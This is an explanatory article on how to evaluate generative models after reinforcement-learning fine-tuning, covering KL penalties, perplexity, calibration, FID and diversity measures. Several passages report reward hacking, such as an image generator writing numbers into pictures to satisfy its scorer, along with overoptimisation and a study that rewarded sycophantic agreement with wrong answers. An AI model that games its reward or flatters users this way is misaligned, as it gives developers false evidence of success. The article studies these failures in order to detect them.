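# How to evaluate a generative model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning

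## What does reinforcement learning change in a generative model, and what must an evaluation show?

A generative model is a computer program, usually a large neural network, that produces new text, images, code or other data. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over outputs. A language model, for example, assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt, and running it draws a reply at random according to those probabilities. Developers first fit the model to a large body of existing data. Many then add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, some procedure scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring outputs more probable.

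Evaluation compares the output distribution of the initial model, just before reinforcement learning began, with that of the fine-tuned model afterwards. Reinforcement learning raises a number called the training reward. This reward only imperfectly represents the intended goal, which is what the makers want from the outputs. Most of the difficulty of evaluation comes from the differences between the reward and the goal.

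### The training loop

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe a loop of three steps. The algorithm samples replies to a prompt from the current model. A reward function turns each reply into a number. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly in favour of the better replies, and the loop starts again from the adjusted model. The basic rule for the adjustment is

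$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where x is the prompt, y a reply, r its reward, θ the parameters and π the model, which formulas call the policy. The baseline b can be, for instance, the average reward of the other replies to the same prompt. A reply that scores above the baseline gains probability, and one that scores below it loses some.

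The rule uses the reward's value but not its derivative, so almost anything that returns a number can serve as the reward. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues used the file size of a JPEG as one of their rewards. They tuned a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture over a series of small steps. They treated each step as a decision and gave the reward only for the finished picture. *Molecular De Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applies the method to a network that writes molecules as strings of characters. Its developers tuned the network to produce molecules without sulphur, and the tuned network's molecules still reflected the probabilities of the original one.

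That dependence on the initial model arises because the algorithm can reinforce only what the model samples. Clay and colleagues tested this by rewarding models for producing one exact film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after about 40 steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Giving partial credit for near misses can loosen this limit.

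### Where the training reward comes from

Four kinds of training reward are common. One comes from a reward model, a network that developers train on people's judgements so that it can score outputs no person has seen. For text, the judgements are usually choices between two replies. The standard fit models the probability that a person prefers the first reply as σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the replies' scores and σ is the logistic function. For images, Black and colleagues used an aesthetic predictor that its developers had fitted to 176,000 human ratings.

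A judge is a language or vision model that scores outputs, often with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for one prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on medical and scientific questions this way. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for turning the judge's verdicts into one reward:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

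Here w is the weight of a criterion, negative for a fault, and g is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 otherwise. Suppose a medical rubric gives weight 5 to advising urgent care, 3 to naming the likely cause and −2 to recommending a drug without asking about allergies. A reply that advises urgent care and avoids the fault, but doesn't name the cause, scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. An empty reply scores 0.2 because it also avoids the fault.

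When a question has a definite answer, a program can check the model's response. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics using a program that extracts the final answer from each solution and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if not.

The last kind is an older automatic metric such as BLEU, which researchers devised to evaluate machine translation. BLEU compares an output with one or more reference texts:

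$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\Big).$$

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in a reference, wₙ is its weight, and BP is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU to train models to follow instructions. They first compared BLEU with people's choices between two replies. With five references per prompt, BLEU agreed with 74.2% of the choices, while always picking the longer reply agreed with 65.1%.

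*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) points out that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job of scoring generated content. The same score can therefore be used in training or in evaluation, and it has the same faults in both. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) sorts those faults by source. A reward model reduces varied human values to one number, an AI judge's scores reflect its own blind spots, and an answer-checker does not assess how the model reached the answer.

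### How far the model moves

Without any restraint, maximising the training reward favours a model that produces only the top-scoring outputs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this would be a defect even if the reward were perfect, since a useful model should still produce a range of outputs. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the initial model. KL divergence measures the movement:

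$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

In this formula p is the new distribution and p_ref the initial one, for a given prompt. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the new model puts probability on outputs that the initial model rarely produced. The KL-regularised objective is to find the distribution p that maximises

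$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where β sets the price of each nat. Its solution is

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big),$$

with Z chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. The proof is short. Substituting p* into the objective gives J(p) = β[log Z − D_KL(p‖p*)], and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is largest when p equals p*. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, give the same objective and solution for image generators.

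For example, a model might have four possible outputs, A, B, C and D, with a reward r of 1 for C and D and 0 for A and B. If β = 0.5, the factor exp(r/β) is 1 for A and B and about 7.39 for C and D.

| Output | Initial probability | Reward | Initial probability × exp(r/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.20 | 1 | 1.48 | 0.51 |
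| D | 0.10 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

Mean reward rises from 0.30 to 0.76, with a divergence of about 0.45 nats. C is still twice as probable as D, because their rewards are equal and training therefore doesn't change their ratio. The objective rises from 0.30 to about 0.54. A model that always produced C would get the full reward of 1, but its divergence would be 1.61 nats and its objective about 0.20, which is lower than before training.

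With a smaller β, training gives up less reward to keep the model close to the initial one. For pass-or-fail rewards, Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that as β shrinks, the solution approaches the initial model with the failing outputs removed and the probability ratios among the rest unchanged. In the example, that limit gives C a probability of two-thirds and D a probability of one-third.

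Real training only approximates this solution. A language model has too many possible replies for the KL divergence to be computed exactly, so algorithms estimate it from samples, and Shah and colleagues show that one popular way of using the estimate does not optimise the stated objective. Some developers omit the penalty. A network also cannot represent every distribution. In Dymetman's five-output example of what may follow, one candidate model passes 93% of the time and stays close to the filtered initial model, while another passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. With a small enough β, the second model scores better on the objective, which helps explain why training so often narrows a model's range. An evaluator can approximate the ideal solution without training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports doing so by drawing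 8,192 replies per prompt from the initial model and reweighting them by their rewards.

### Overfitting and overoptimisation

KL divergence measures how much the model changed, so a small value does not show that the change was for the better. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that, under idealised training from the initial model with a pass-or-fail reward, the divergence cannot exceed the rise in the pass rate divided by β. In the four-output example, this limit is 0.92 nats.

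Suppose the developers really want A and D, and C earns its reward through a fault in the scoring. The initial model produces A or D half the time, but the fine-tuned model does so only 39% of the time. The mean reward still rises from 0.30 to 0.76 and the divergence is still 0.45 nats, so neither measure reveals the decline.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes this failure from the more familiar one of overfitting. An overfitted model has learned its training examples too closely, so its score on the same measure rises for those examples and falls for new ones. In overoptimisation, the score rises on new prompts too, because the model has become better at earning it, but performance on the intended goal gets worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that performance on the goal typically improves at first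 and declines only with further training.

Testing on new prompts therefore exposes overfitting but can miss overoptimisation entirely. For example, Black and colleagues trained an image generator to draw a given number of animals and used a vision-language model in the scoring. The generator learned to write the number into the picture. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. A test with different animals and the same scorer would probably have rewarded written numbers too.

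### Four claims and their evidence

"The fine-tuned model is better" can stand for any of four claims:

1. The training reward rose on prompts that training did not use.
2. The outputs serve the intended goal better.
3. The model lost nothing of value.
4. The training reward caused the gain.

For the first, the evaluator scores both models with the training reward on held-out prompts, which were not used in training or in any choice made during it. Black and colleagues trained for aesthetic quality on 45 animals, then measured the same score on 38 other animals and 50 everyday objects. The gain carried over very well to the new animals and less well to the objects. Sampling settings and chance also affect the scores. Shah and colleagues averaged 32 answers per question over three training runs, and sampled at the same temperature (the setting for randomness) as in training.

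Judging whether the outputs serve the intended goal requires evidence that training did not optimise, such as human evaluation or scores from a judge not used in training. Chang and colleagues trained on BLEU, but a higher BLEU score would have been weak evidence that the replies were useful. They also ran four instruction-following benchmarks and asked people to compare the outputs, which people found about as good as those of models trained with a reward model. The further the reward is from the goal, the more outside evidence a developer needs. In mathematics, rewarding a correct final answer is close to the goal if the user wants only the answer, but further from it if the user also wants sound reasoning.

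The hardest of the four to establish is that nothing of value was lost, because no list of valued properties is complete. An evaluator has to choose which properties matter and measure each one before and after training. Most lists should include diversity, meaning how much the outputs for the same prompt differ. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that diversity fell steadily as reward rose. Passaro and colleagues compared image generators that had reached the same reward and found up to 29% more diversity under their own method than under the usual KL penalty, so reward alone does not show how much diversity a model has lost. The list should also include abilities outside the training task. Shah and colleagues, for example, tested their mathematics-trained models on college physics, chemistry and biology.

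To show that the reward caused the gain, the evaluator needs comparison runs that differ in the reward and as little else as possible. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, with BLEU as the reward and raised its average benchmark score from 34.3 to 44.6. The same algorithm with random rewards reached only 35.3, which is good evidence that the content of the reward mattered. Ordinary supervised training on the same examples reached 40.0, so over half of the gain could be had without reinforcement learning. On another model, Llama-3.1-8B, supervised training scored slightly higher than reinforcement learning with BLEU, at 33.2 against 32.2.

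Clay and colleagues report that random rewards can improve a model's mathematics when the training prompts are all mathematical and the model already gives correct answers a high probability. With a broad mix of prompts, random rewards made models worse. A control run therefore has to use the same initial model and prompts as the run it is meant to explain.

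## Why can likelihood miss what the training changed?

The traditional measure of a generative model is the log-likelihood of held-out human-made texts or images, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each of them. For text, researchers usually convert the result into perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big).$$

Here x is a text of T tokens (words or pieces of words), and π(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) is the probability the model assigns to token xₜ given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

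Developers pretrain a language model to lower its perplexity on human data. Reinforcement learning has a different aim, and when it succeeds, this perplexity should normally rise.

### Why successful training raises perplexity

If the held-out data come from a distribution p, the average loss of a model q is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log q(x)] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q),$$

where H(p), the entropy, depends only on the data. The loss is lowest when q equals p. Pretraining moves the model towards that point. Reinforcement learning moves it towards outputs with high reward, and so away from the data, even if the reward is perfect.

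In the four-output example, the initial model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Suppose that each output is a single token, the held-out data follow this same distribution, and the developers want C and D. Rewarding C and D with β = 0.5 raises perplexity from 3.6 to 5.8. If a faulty reward favours only B instead, perplexity also rises to 5.8, because B's initial probability of 0.30 equals that of C and D together.

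| Measure | Initial model | After rewarding C and D | After rewarding only B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on data from the initial distribution | 3.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| KL divergence from the initial model, in nats | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Perplexity of the model's own outputs under the initial model | 3.6 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Probability of C or D | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

The average loss rises by exactly the same amount in both cases. The increase is log Z − E_p[r]/β, or 1.07 − 0.60 = 0.47 nats, and both terms depend only on the total initial probability of the outputs the reward favours, not on which outputs those are. The mean training reward is also the same, at 0.76.

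In the example, an evaluator can avoid the problem by measuring perplexity only on good outputs. On data made up of C and D in their initial ratio, perplexity falls from 6.3 to 2.5 under the good reward and rises to 18.4 under the faulty one. This method is harder to apply to real replies, because people can write a good reply in many ways and a model may come to prefer good replies that look unlike the collected ones.

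In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared the base language models Llama 2 and OLMo with versions adapted by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They measured perplexity on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, recent news and conversations with chat assistants. The adapted models had consistently higher perplexity, even on the conversations, which resemble the data used to adapt them. Training both versions further on each collection did not close the gap. However, the adapted models had lower perplexity on text they had generated than the base models had on theirs. The adapted models gave their top choice for the next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models.

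Some of that rise could come from sharper probabilities alone, since a model that puts too much probability on its top choice scores much worse when the text continues differently. Li and colleagues therefore also counted how many wrong tokens each model ranked above the right one when predicting the last word of a passage. The average rose from 7.6 to 10.0 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, so the ranking got worse too. Their comparison starts from the base model, before any instruction training, so it cannot show how much of the decline came from reinforcement learning.

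### Good samples and good likelihood are separate properties

Likelihood can fail to track output quality even without reinforcement learning. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, showed that a model can produce good samples with poor likelihood, or the reverse. Their simplest example is a lookup table that stores training images and returns one at random. Every sample looks real, but the table's held-out likelihood is very low because it gives almost no probability to new images. Similarly, a fine-tuned language model that always gave the same excellent reply to a prompt would have very low likelihood on held-out replies.

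For the opposite case, they mix a model p with excellent likelihood and a model q that produces noise:

$$\log[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)] \ge \log p(x) - \log 100.$$

The mixture produces noise 99% of the time, yet its log-likelihood is at most 4.61 nats per image lower than the good model's. Different models' log-likelihoods can differ by thousands of nats even on images of 32 by 32 pixels. For text, 4.61 nats over a 500-token reply is less than 0.01 nats per token, so a model that wrote gibberish in 99 of 100 replies could have a perplexity less than 1% higher than a good model's.

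Theis and colleagues concluded that evaluators should test a model directly on its intended use, not that likelihood is a bad measure. The mixture would still do well at removing noise from a photograph, because the photograph is enough to show that p is the relevant part. But people who use a fine-tuned model mostly see its samples, and evaluators can learn little about those from likelihood on human data.

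### Measuring perplexity on the models' own outputs

Perplexity is more informative when one model is used to compute the perplexity of another model's outputs. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) did this for models trained on about 40,000 mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. It used the initial model to compute the perplexity of solutions sampled from checkpoints saved during training, and used each checkpoint to compute the perplexity of solutions sampled from the initial model.

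As training went on, the checkpoints' solutions became more probable under the initial model, while the initial model's solutions, even the correct ones, became less probable under the checkpoints. Training had concentrated the model on solutions that it already favoured. Accuracy improved mostly on problems where correct solutions had been probable from the start, and it tended to fall where they had been improbable.

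Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to how the algorithm samples solutions. The expected update for a solution is proportional to its current probability, so a common correct solution gains far more probability than a rare one. If every sampled solution to a problem is wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem, and learning to solve other problems can make the correct solutions to that problem even rarer.

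These measurements show where the probability went, but not whether the change was good. In the four-output example, the good reward makes the model's outputs less probable under the initial model (a perplexity of 5.2), and the faulty reward makes them more probable (3.4). Perplexity also does not identify which behaviour changed. Nguyen and colleagues had to classify the solutions to find that one model had moved from writing code to reasoning in ordinary language. Code had been more accurate on one of the test benchmarks.

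### KL divergence as a measured distance

KL divergence can still measure how far the fine-tuned model has moved from the initial one, although it is not strictly a distance, because its value depends on the direction. The KL penalty in training uses D_KL(π‖π_ref), which averages over the fine-tuned model's outputs. The rise in held-out perplexity corresponds to the reverse direction, which averages over the data. In the example the two are close, at 0.45 and 0.47 nats.

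The two directions of the divergence can also differ greatly. Suppose training removes D and leaves the ratios among A, B and C unchanged. The divergence is only 0.11 nats when averaged over the fine-tuned model's outputs, but it is infinite when averaged over the initial model's outputs, because the new model gives zero probability to D, which the initial model produced a tenth of the time. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this is why the usual penalty does little to stop a model from losing solutions. An evaluator who wants to detect such losses should measure both directions.

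The simplest way to estimate the divergence from samples is to draw replies from the fine-tuned model and average log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). In the example, every C or D contributes 0.93 nats and every A or B contributes −1.07. The average approaches 0.45 as the sample grows, but an estimate from a small sample can be far off, or even negative, which a true KL divergence never is. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proposes a less noisy estimator that replaces the log-ratio of the drawn token, at each position in a sampled reply, with the exact average over all possible next tokens. This estimator is still correct on average, and its variance is never higher than the simple method's. Some other estimators in use have unbounded variance.

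Diffusion models make the calculation harder. Theis and colleagues noted that the likelihood of a model with hidden intermediate variables often requires an intractable integral. In a diffusion model, these variables are the partly denoised images. Many sequences of them can end in the same final image, so computing its exact probability requires integrating over all of those sequences. With the usual random sampler, evaluators can compute only a lower bound on the log-likelihood. They can also compare two models step by step. Each step normally adds Gaussian noise of a fixed variance σ², so the divergence between the models at that step is the squared distance between their predicted means, divided by 2σ². The expected sum over the steps is an upper bound on the divergence between the models' distributions of final images. This bound may be well above the true value, because two models can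 produce the same final images through different sequences.

Equal divergences can result from opposite changes, as the rewards for C and D and for B show, or from changes of very different importance. Suppose a model opens half of its replies with "Hello" and half with "Hi". Training it always to use "Hello" produces a divergence of 0.69 nats. If the model is equally split between telling a patient to take a drug and telling the patient not to, training it always to recommend the drug also produces a divergence of 0.69 nats. Two training methods can therefore reach the same divergence with very different effects on behaviour. Gao and colleagues found such differences between reinforcement learning and choosing the best of several samples.

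### Calibration after reinforcement learning

A model's probabilities can also tell users how far to trust an answer, provided that the model is calibrated. Among answers given with 70% confidence, 70% should be right. The most common summary is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts N answers into M bins by confidence and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

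where acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in bin Bₘ.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) explains why pretraining tends to produce calibration. If a model gives its top answers 70% probability but they are right only 60% of the time, it can lower its loss by moving some of that probability to other answers. Pretraining should therefore remove the error, as long as the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

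A reward for correct answers doesn't encourage a model to give each answer as often as it is right. Suppose that for some type of question, one answer is right 60% of the time and another is right the other 40%. A calibrated model that gives them in those proportions gets an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A model that always gives the first answer gets 0.60, so training favours putting all the probability on that answer.

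An early result suggested that the damage to calibration was easy to repair. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, and its calibration looked very poor. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities without changing their order, largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. With two possible answers, that temperature turns a confidence of 95% into about 76%. They called it a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that temperature could not undo.

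In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that instruction training made LLaMA-7B's calibration worse, but that applying RLHF afterwards caused no significant further rise in ECE over three passes through the data. Nakkiran and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in models built on Mistral-7B. The version with further preference training was significantly worse calibrated than the version with only supervised instruction training. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) also reported a high ECE after preference training, 14–20% on multiple-choice questions. They argue that a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on the preferred reply does the same with the options A to D. Further training designed to restore calibration reduced the ECE to 2–7%.

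Differences in training could explain much of the conflict. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. In their instruction-training experiments, LoRA harmed calibration less than full training did, so it may have limited the harm during RLHF as well. Their model had also lost calibration before RLHF began. For preference training, the Mistral comparison used direct preference optimisation, which fits a model to pairs of replies without sampling new ones. This method is closely related to reinforcement learning but not the same, so the result is only indirect evidence about the loop described earlier.

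Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a reward for correct answers and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. Average confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. ECE can fall just because accuracy improves, so they also measured the error using only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy. This overconfidence error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 even though the model was solving more problems, which is good evidence that training damaged calibration. The variance of confidence also fell, from 0.006 to about 0.001. If right and wrong answers both get a confidence near 0.98, a single temperature setting may not separate them.

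Without a term that rewards randomness, a policy earns the same reward whether it puts all its probability on one correct solution or spreads it over several. The reward therefore permits collapse onto a single solution but doesn't require it, so Ma and colleagues go too far when they offer a proof that the best policy must collapse. Either way, the policy puts all its probability on one final answer, and the model becomes overconfident if it stays that certain on new problems that it gets wrong.

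Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, used the same model and algorithm but rewarded agreement with planted wrong answers. Despite the title, ECE on 1,000 multiple-choice questions rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, a statistically insignificant change (p = 0.38). The training was short, and the initial model often corrected the planted answers, so this is weak evidence that such a reward is harmless. Also, Ma and colleagues tested full solutions in the subject the model was trained on, while Sahoo measured the probabilities the model gave the letters A to D on general questions, before it had written anything.

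The choice of confidence signal matters in other comparisons too. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated statements of confidence, or the reverse. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence a third way in over 650 evaluations, as the share of 50 sampled replies to each question that gave the most common answer. By that measure, base models were well calibrated when they answered directly but underconfident in mathematics when they reasoned step by step. Their most common answer was almost always right on the easier problems, but it often led by only a small margin. An evaluator who compares a base model answering directly with a fine-tuned model that reasons first could therefore blame reinforcement learning for an effect of the reasoning.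 Asking a model to rate its own answer creates another problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) attributes much of the miscalibration of instruction-trained models to overconfidence when they assess their own answers.

Developers can train for calibration directly, usually by having the model state its confidence and rewarding it for the accuracy of that confidence as well as of its answer. Ma and colleagues found that two earlier methods of this kind reduced overconfidence but lost some accuracy in mathematics. Their own method, which rewards the solution and the stated confidence separately, matched the accuracy of ordinary training and reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.435 in the initial model to 0.128. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also reports that rewarding correctness does not produce calibration. Its method uses a differentiable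 calculation to get the confidence from the model instead of having the model write a number, and it improved both accuracy and calibration in mathematics and code.

ECE alone is not enough to judge such methods, because a model can bring it close to zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore also describe the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, which is lowest only when the confidences match the true frequencies. They reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none included a measure of calibration.

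## What do sample-quality scores miss?

Likelihood on human data is a poor guide to the outputs users see, so evaluators usually score samples from the model instead. Most of these scores are computed on one output at a time. An aesthetic predictor, for example, estimates how attractive people would find an image. ImageReward and PickScore, two networks trained on people's choices between images, also account for how well the image fits the prompt. Evaluators average the scores over many outputs and compare the averages before and after training.

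An average of per-sample quality scores can't detect repetition, however many samples you draw, because the calculation never compares one sample with another. Whatever the score, a model that produces only the highest-scoring output gets the highest possible average.

Even a tiny difference in reward can train a model to always give the same reply. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two replies, where 51% of people prefer the first. An accurate reward model scores the first reply only 0.04 higher, but without a penalty, the policy that maximizes reward always produces it. A KL penalty makes much difference only if its weight, β, is large enough. If the initial model is evenly split between the replies, the optimal fine-tuned model gives the first one 51% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at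 β = 0.01.

Scores for single outputs detect some kinds of damage. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) distinguish semantic collapse, in which images lose recognisable content, from diversity collapse, in which they become alike. They test for the first with prompt-match scores for individual images and for the second with distances between pairs of images. When they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for aesthetic quality, two existing methods reached high aesthetic scores, but prompt-match scores and distances between images fell sharply.

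### Fréchet distance and FID

The best-known measure of a whole distribution of images is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). The evaluator collects a set of generated images and a reference set, traditionally of real images. Inception-v3, a network trained to classify images, turns each one into a list of numbers, or features, that describe its content. The evaluator then computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features in each set, and finds the distance between two Gaussian distributions with those means and covariances:

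$$\mathrm{FD}(p,q)=\|\mu_p-\mu_q\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\Big(\Sigma_p+\Sigma_q-2\big(\Sigma_q^{1/2}\Sigma_p\Sigma_q^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

The first term grows when the average image changes, and the second when the spread of the images changes. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μₚ − μ_q)² + (σₚ − σ_q)², where σ is the standard deviation. Two sets with the same mean and covariance have a distance of zero even if they differ in other ways. The distance also depends on the choice of features. Passaro and colleagues cite evidence that Inception features poorly match people's judgements of modern image generators, so they also use features from DINOv2, a newer network.

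Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids the Gaussian assumption:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(p,q)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Here x and x′ are independent samples from p, y and y′ are independent samples from q, and the kernel k measures how similar two samples are. If p and q are the same, the three averages are equal and the terms cancel. For suitable kernels, the result is zero only if p and q are the same. One version uses distances instead of similarities. It takes the average distance between the two sets of samples and subtracts half the average distance within each set.

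### Intended change and damage look the same

Both measures give a distance from a reference, but reinforcement learning is meant to move the model. Suppose developers want brighter images, and for one prompt the initial model produces images with a brightness of 0 and 2 equally often. The table compares three possible fine-tuned models, with brightness as the only feature.

| Measure | Initial model: 0 or 2 | Brighter: 1 or 3 | Always 1 | Always 3 |
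|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Fréchet distance from the initial model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| MMD² from the initial model (distance version) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Average difference between two images | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The model that produces brightness 1 or 3 did what the developers wanted. The model that always produces brightness 1 lost all its variety and gained nothing, yet the two models score the same on both distances. The model that repeats a single image has the highest average brightness.

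Pooling images from many prompts causes a further problem, because the variance of the pooled features has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f)=\mathbb{E}_c[\mathrm{Cov}(f\mid c)]+\mathrm{Cov}_c(\mathbb{E}[f\mid c]),$$

where f is the features and c the prompt. The first part is the variety within each prompt, and the second comes from the differences between prompts. Suppose a second prompt gives images with a brightness of 6 or 8. A fine-tuned model that always produces 1 for the first prompt and 7 for the second has lost all variety within both. Its Fréchet distance from the initial model is 1 for each prompt separately, but only 0.026 for the pooled images, because the difference between the prompts accounts for most of the variance.

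*Conditional Vendi Score* (2024) proposes a diversity measure that separates the variety a model adds from the variety in its prompts. It was tested on Stable Diffusion XL images of ten types of animal. As more types appeared, the score grew quickly when the prompts left the type open but barely grew when they named it.

### Diversity within a prompt

The most direct way to detect repetition is to generate several outputs for the same prompt and average the distance between them. DreamSim, a network trained to match people's judgements of visual similarity, represents each image as a vector z of length 1. DreamSim diversity is

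$$\mathrm{Div}(p)=\mathbb{E}[1-z(x)\cdot z(x')]=1-\|\mathbb{E}[z(x)]\|^2,$$

which is zero when all the images have the same vector. Another common distance, LPIPS, responds mainly to colour and texture, while DreamSim also captures layout, pose and content.

The Vendi score estimates how many kinds of output there are, which an average distance does not show. The evaluator builds a matrix of the similarities between all n outputs, divides it by n, and computes exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ) from the eigenvalues λᵢ of the result. Sixteen identical outputs score 1, sixteen completely dissimilar ones score 16, and eight copies each of two completely dissimilar outputs score 2.

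These measures need no reference set, so they don't penalise a model merely because fine-tuning has shifted its outputs. They also don't measure quality, so a model that produced random noise could score very well.

Precision and recall are meant to measure quality and coverage separately. Precision is the share of generated samples that fall within the range of the reference distribution, and recall is the share of reference samples that fall within the range of the generated distribution. Evaluators often estimate each range by drawing a ball around every sample in feature space, out to its kth nearest neighbour. A model that stops producing some kinds of image can keep perfect precision, but its recall falls.

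Precision and recall can both be perfect even when a model's outputs are in badly wrong proportions. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a reference set made up mostly of orange tabby and calico cats, with a few caracals. A model that produces mostly caracals but covers the same range scores perfectly on both. This weakness matters for reinforcement learning because the ideal solution of the KL-regularised objective multiplies each of the initial model's output probabilities by a positive factor, which leaves the set of possible outputs unchanged. Its exact precision and recall, measured against the initial model, therefore stay at 1 however concentrated it becomes. Estimates from limited samples fall only once the rarer outputs stop appearing.

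Alaa and colleagues take the smallest region that contains a share α of the reference distribution and measure the share of generated samples inside it. If the distributions match, this share is also α. They repeat the comparison for every α, then do the same with the two distributions swapped. Only identical distributions give a share of α in every comparison, so the method detects changed proportions, but it also counts intended changes as errors.

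### Reward rose while images became alike

Passaro and colleagues tested these measures on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained it for GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right arrangement, and separately for writing legible text in images. For each of 256 test prompts, they generated 64 images from every model, starting from the same 64 random noise samples. They measured drift as the Fréchet distance from the initial model's images for the same prompt, averaged over prompts. This removes the effects of pooling and of any mismatch between the initial model and real photographs. These values are much larger than ordinary FID scores and useful only for comparing models within the study.

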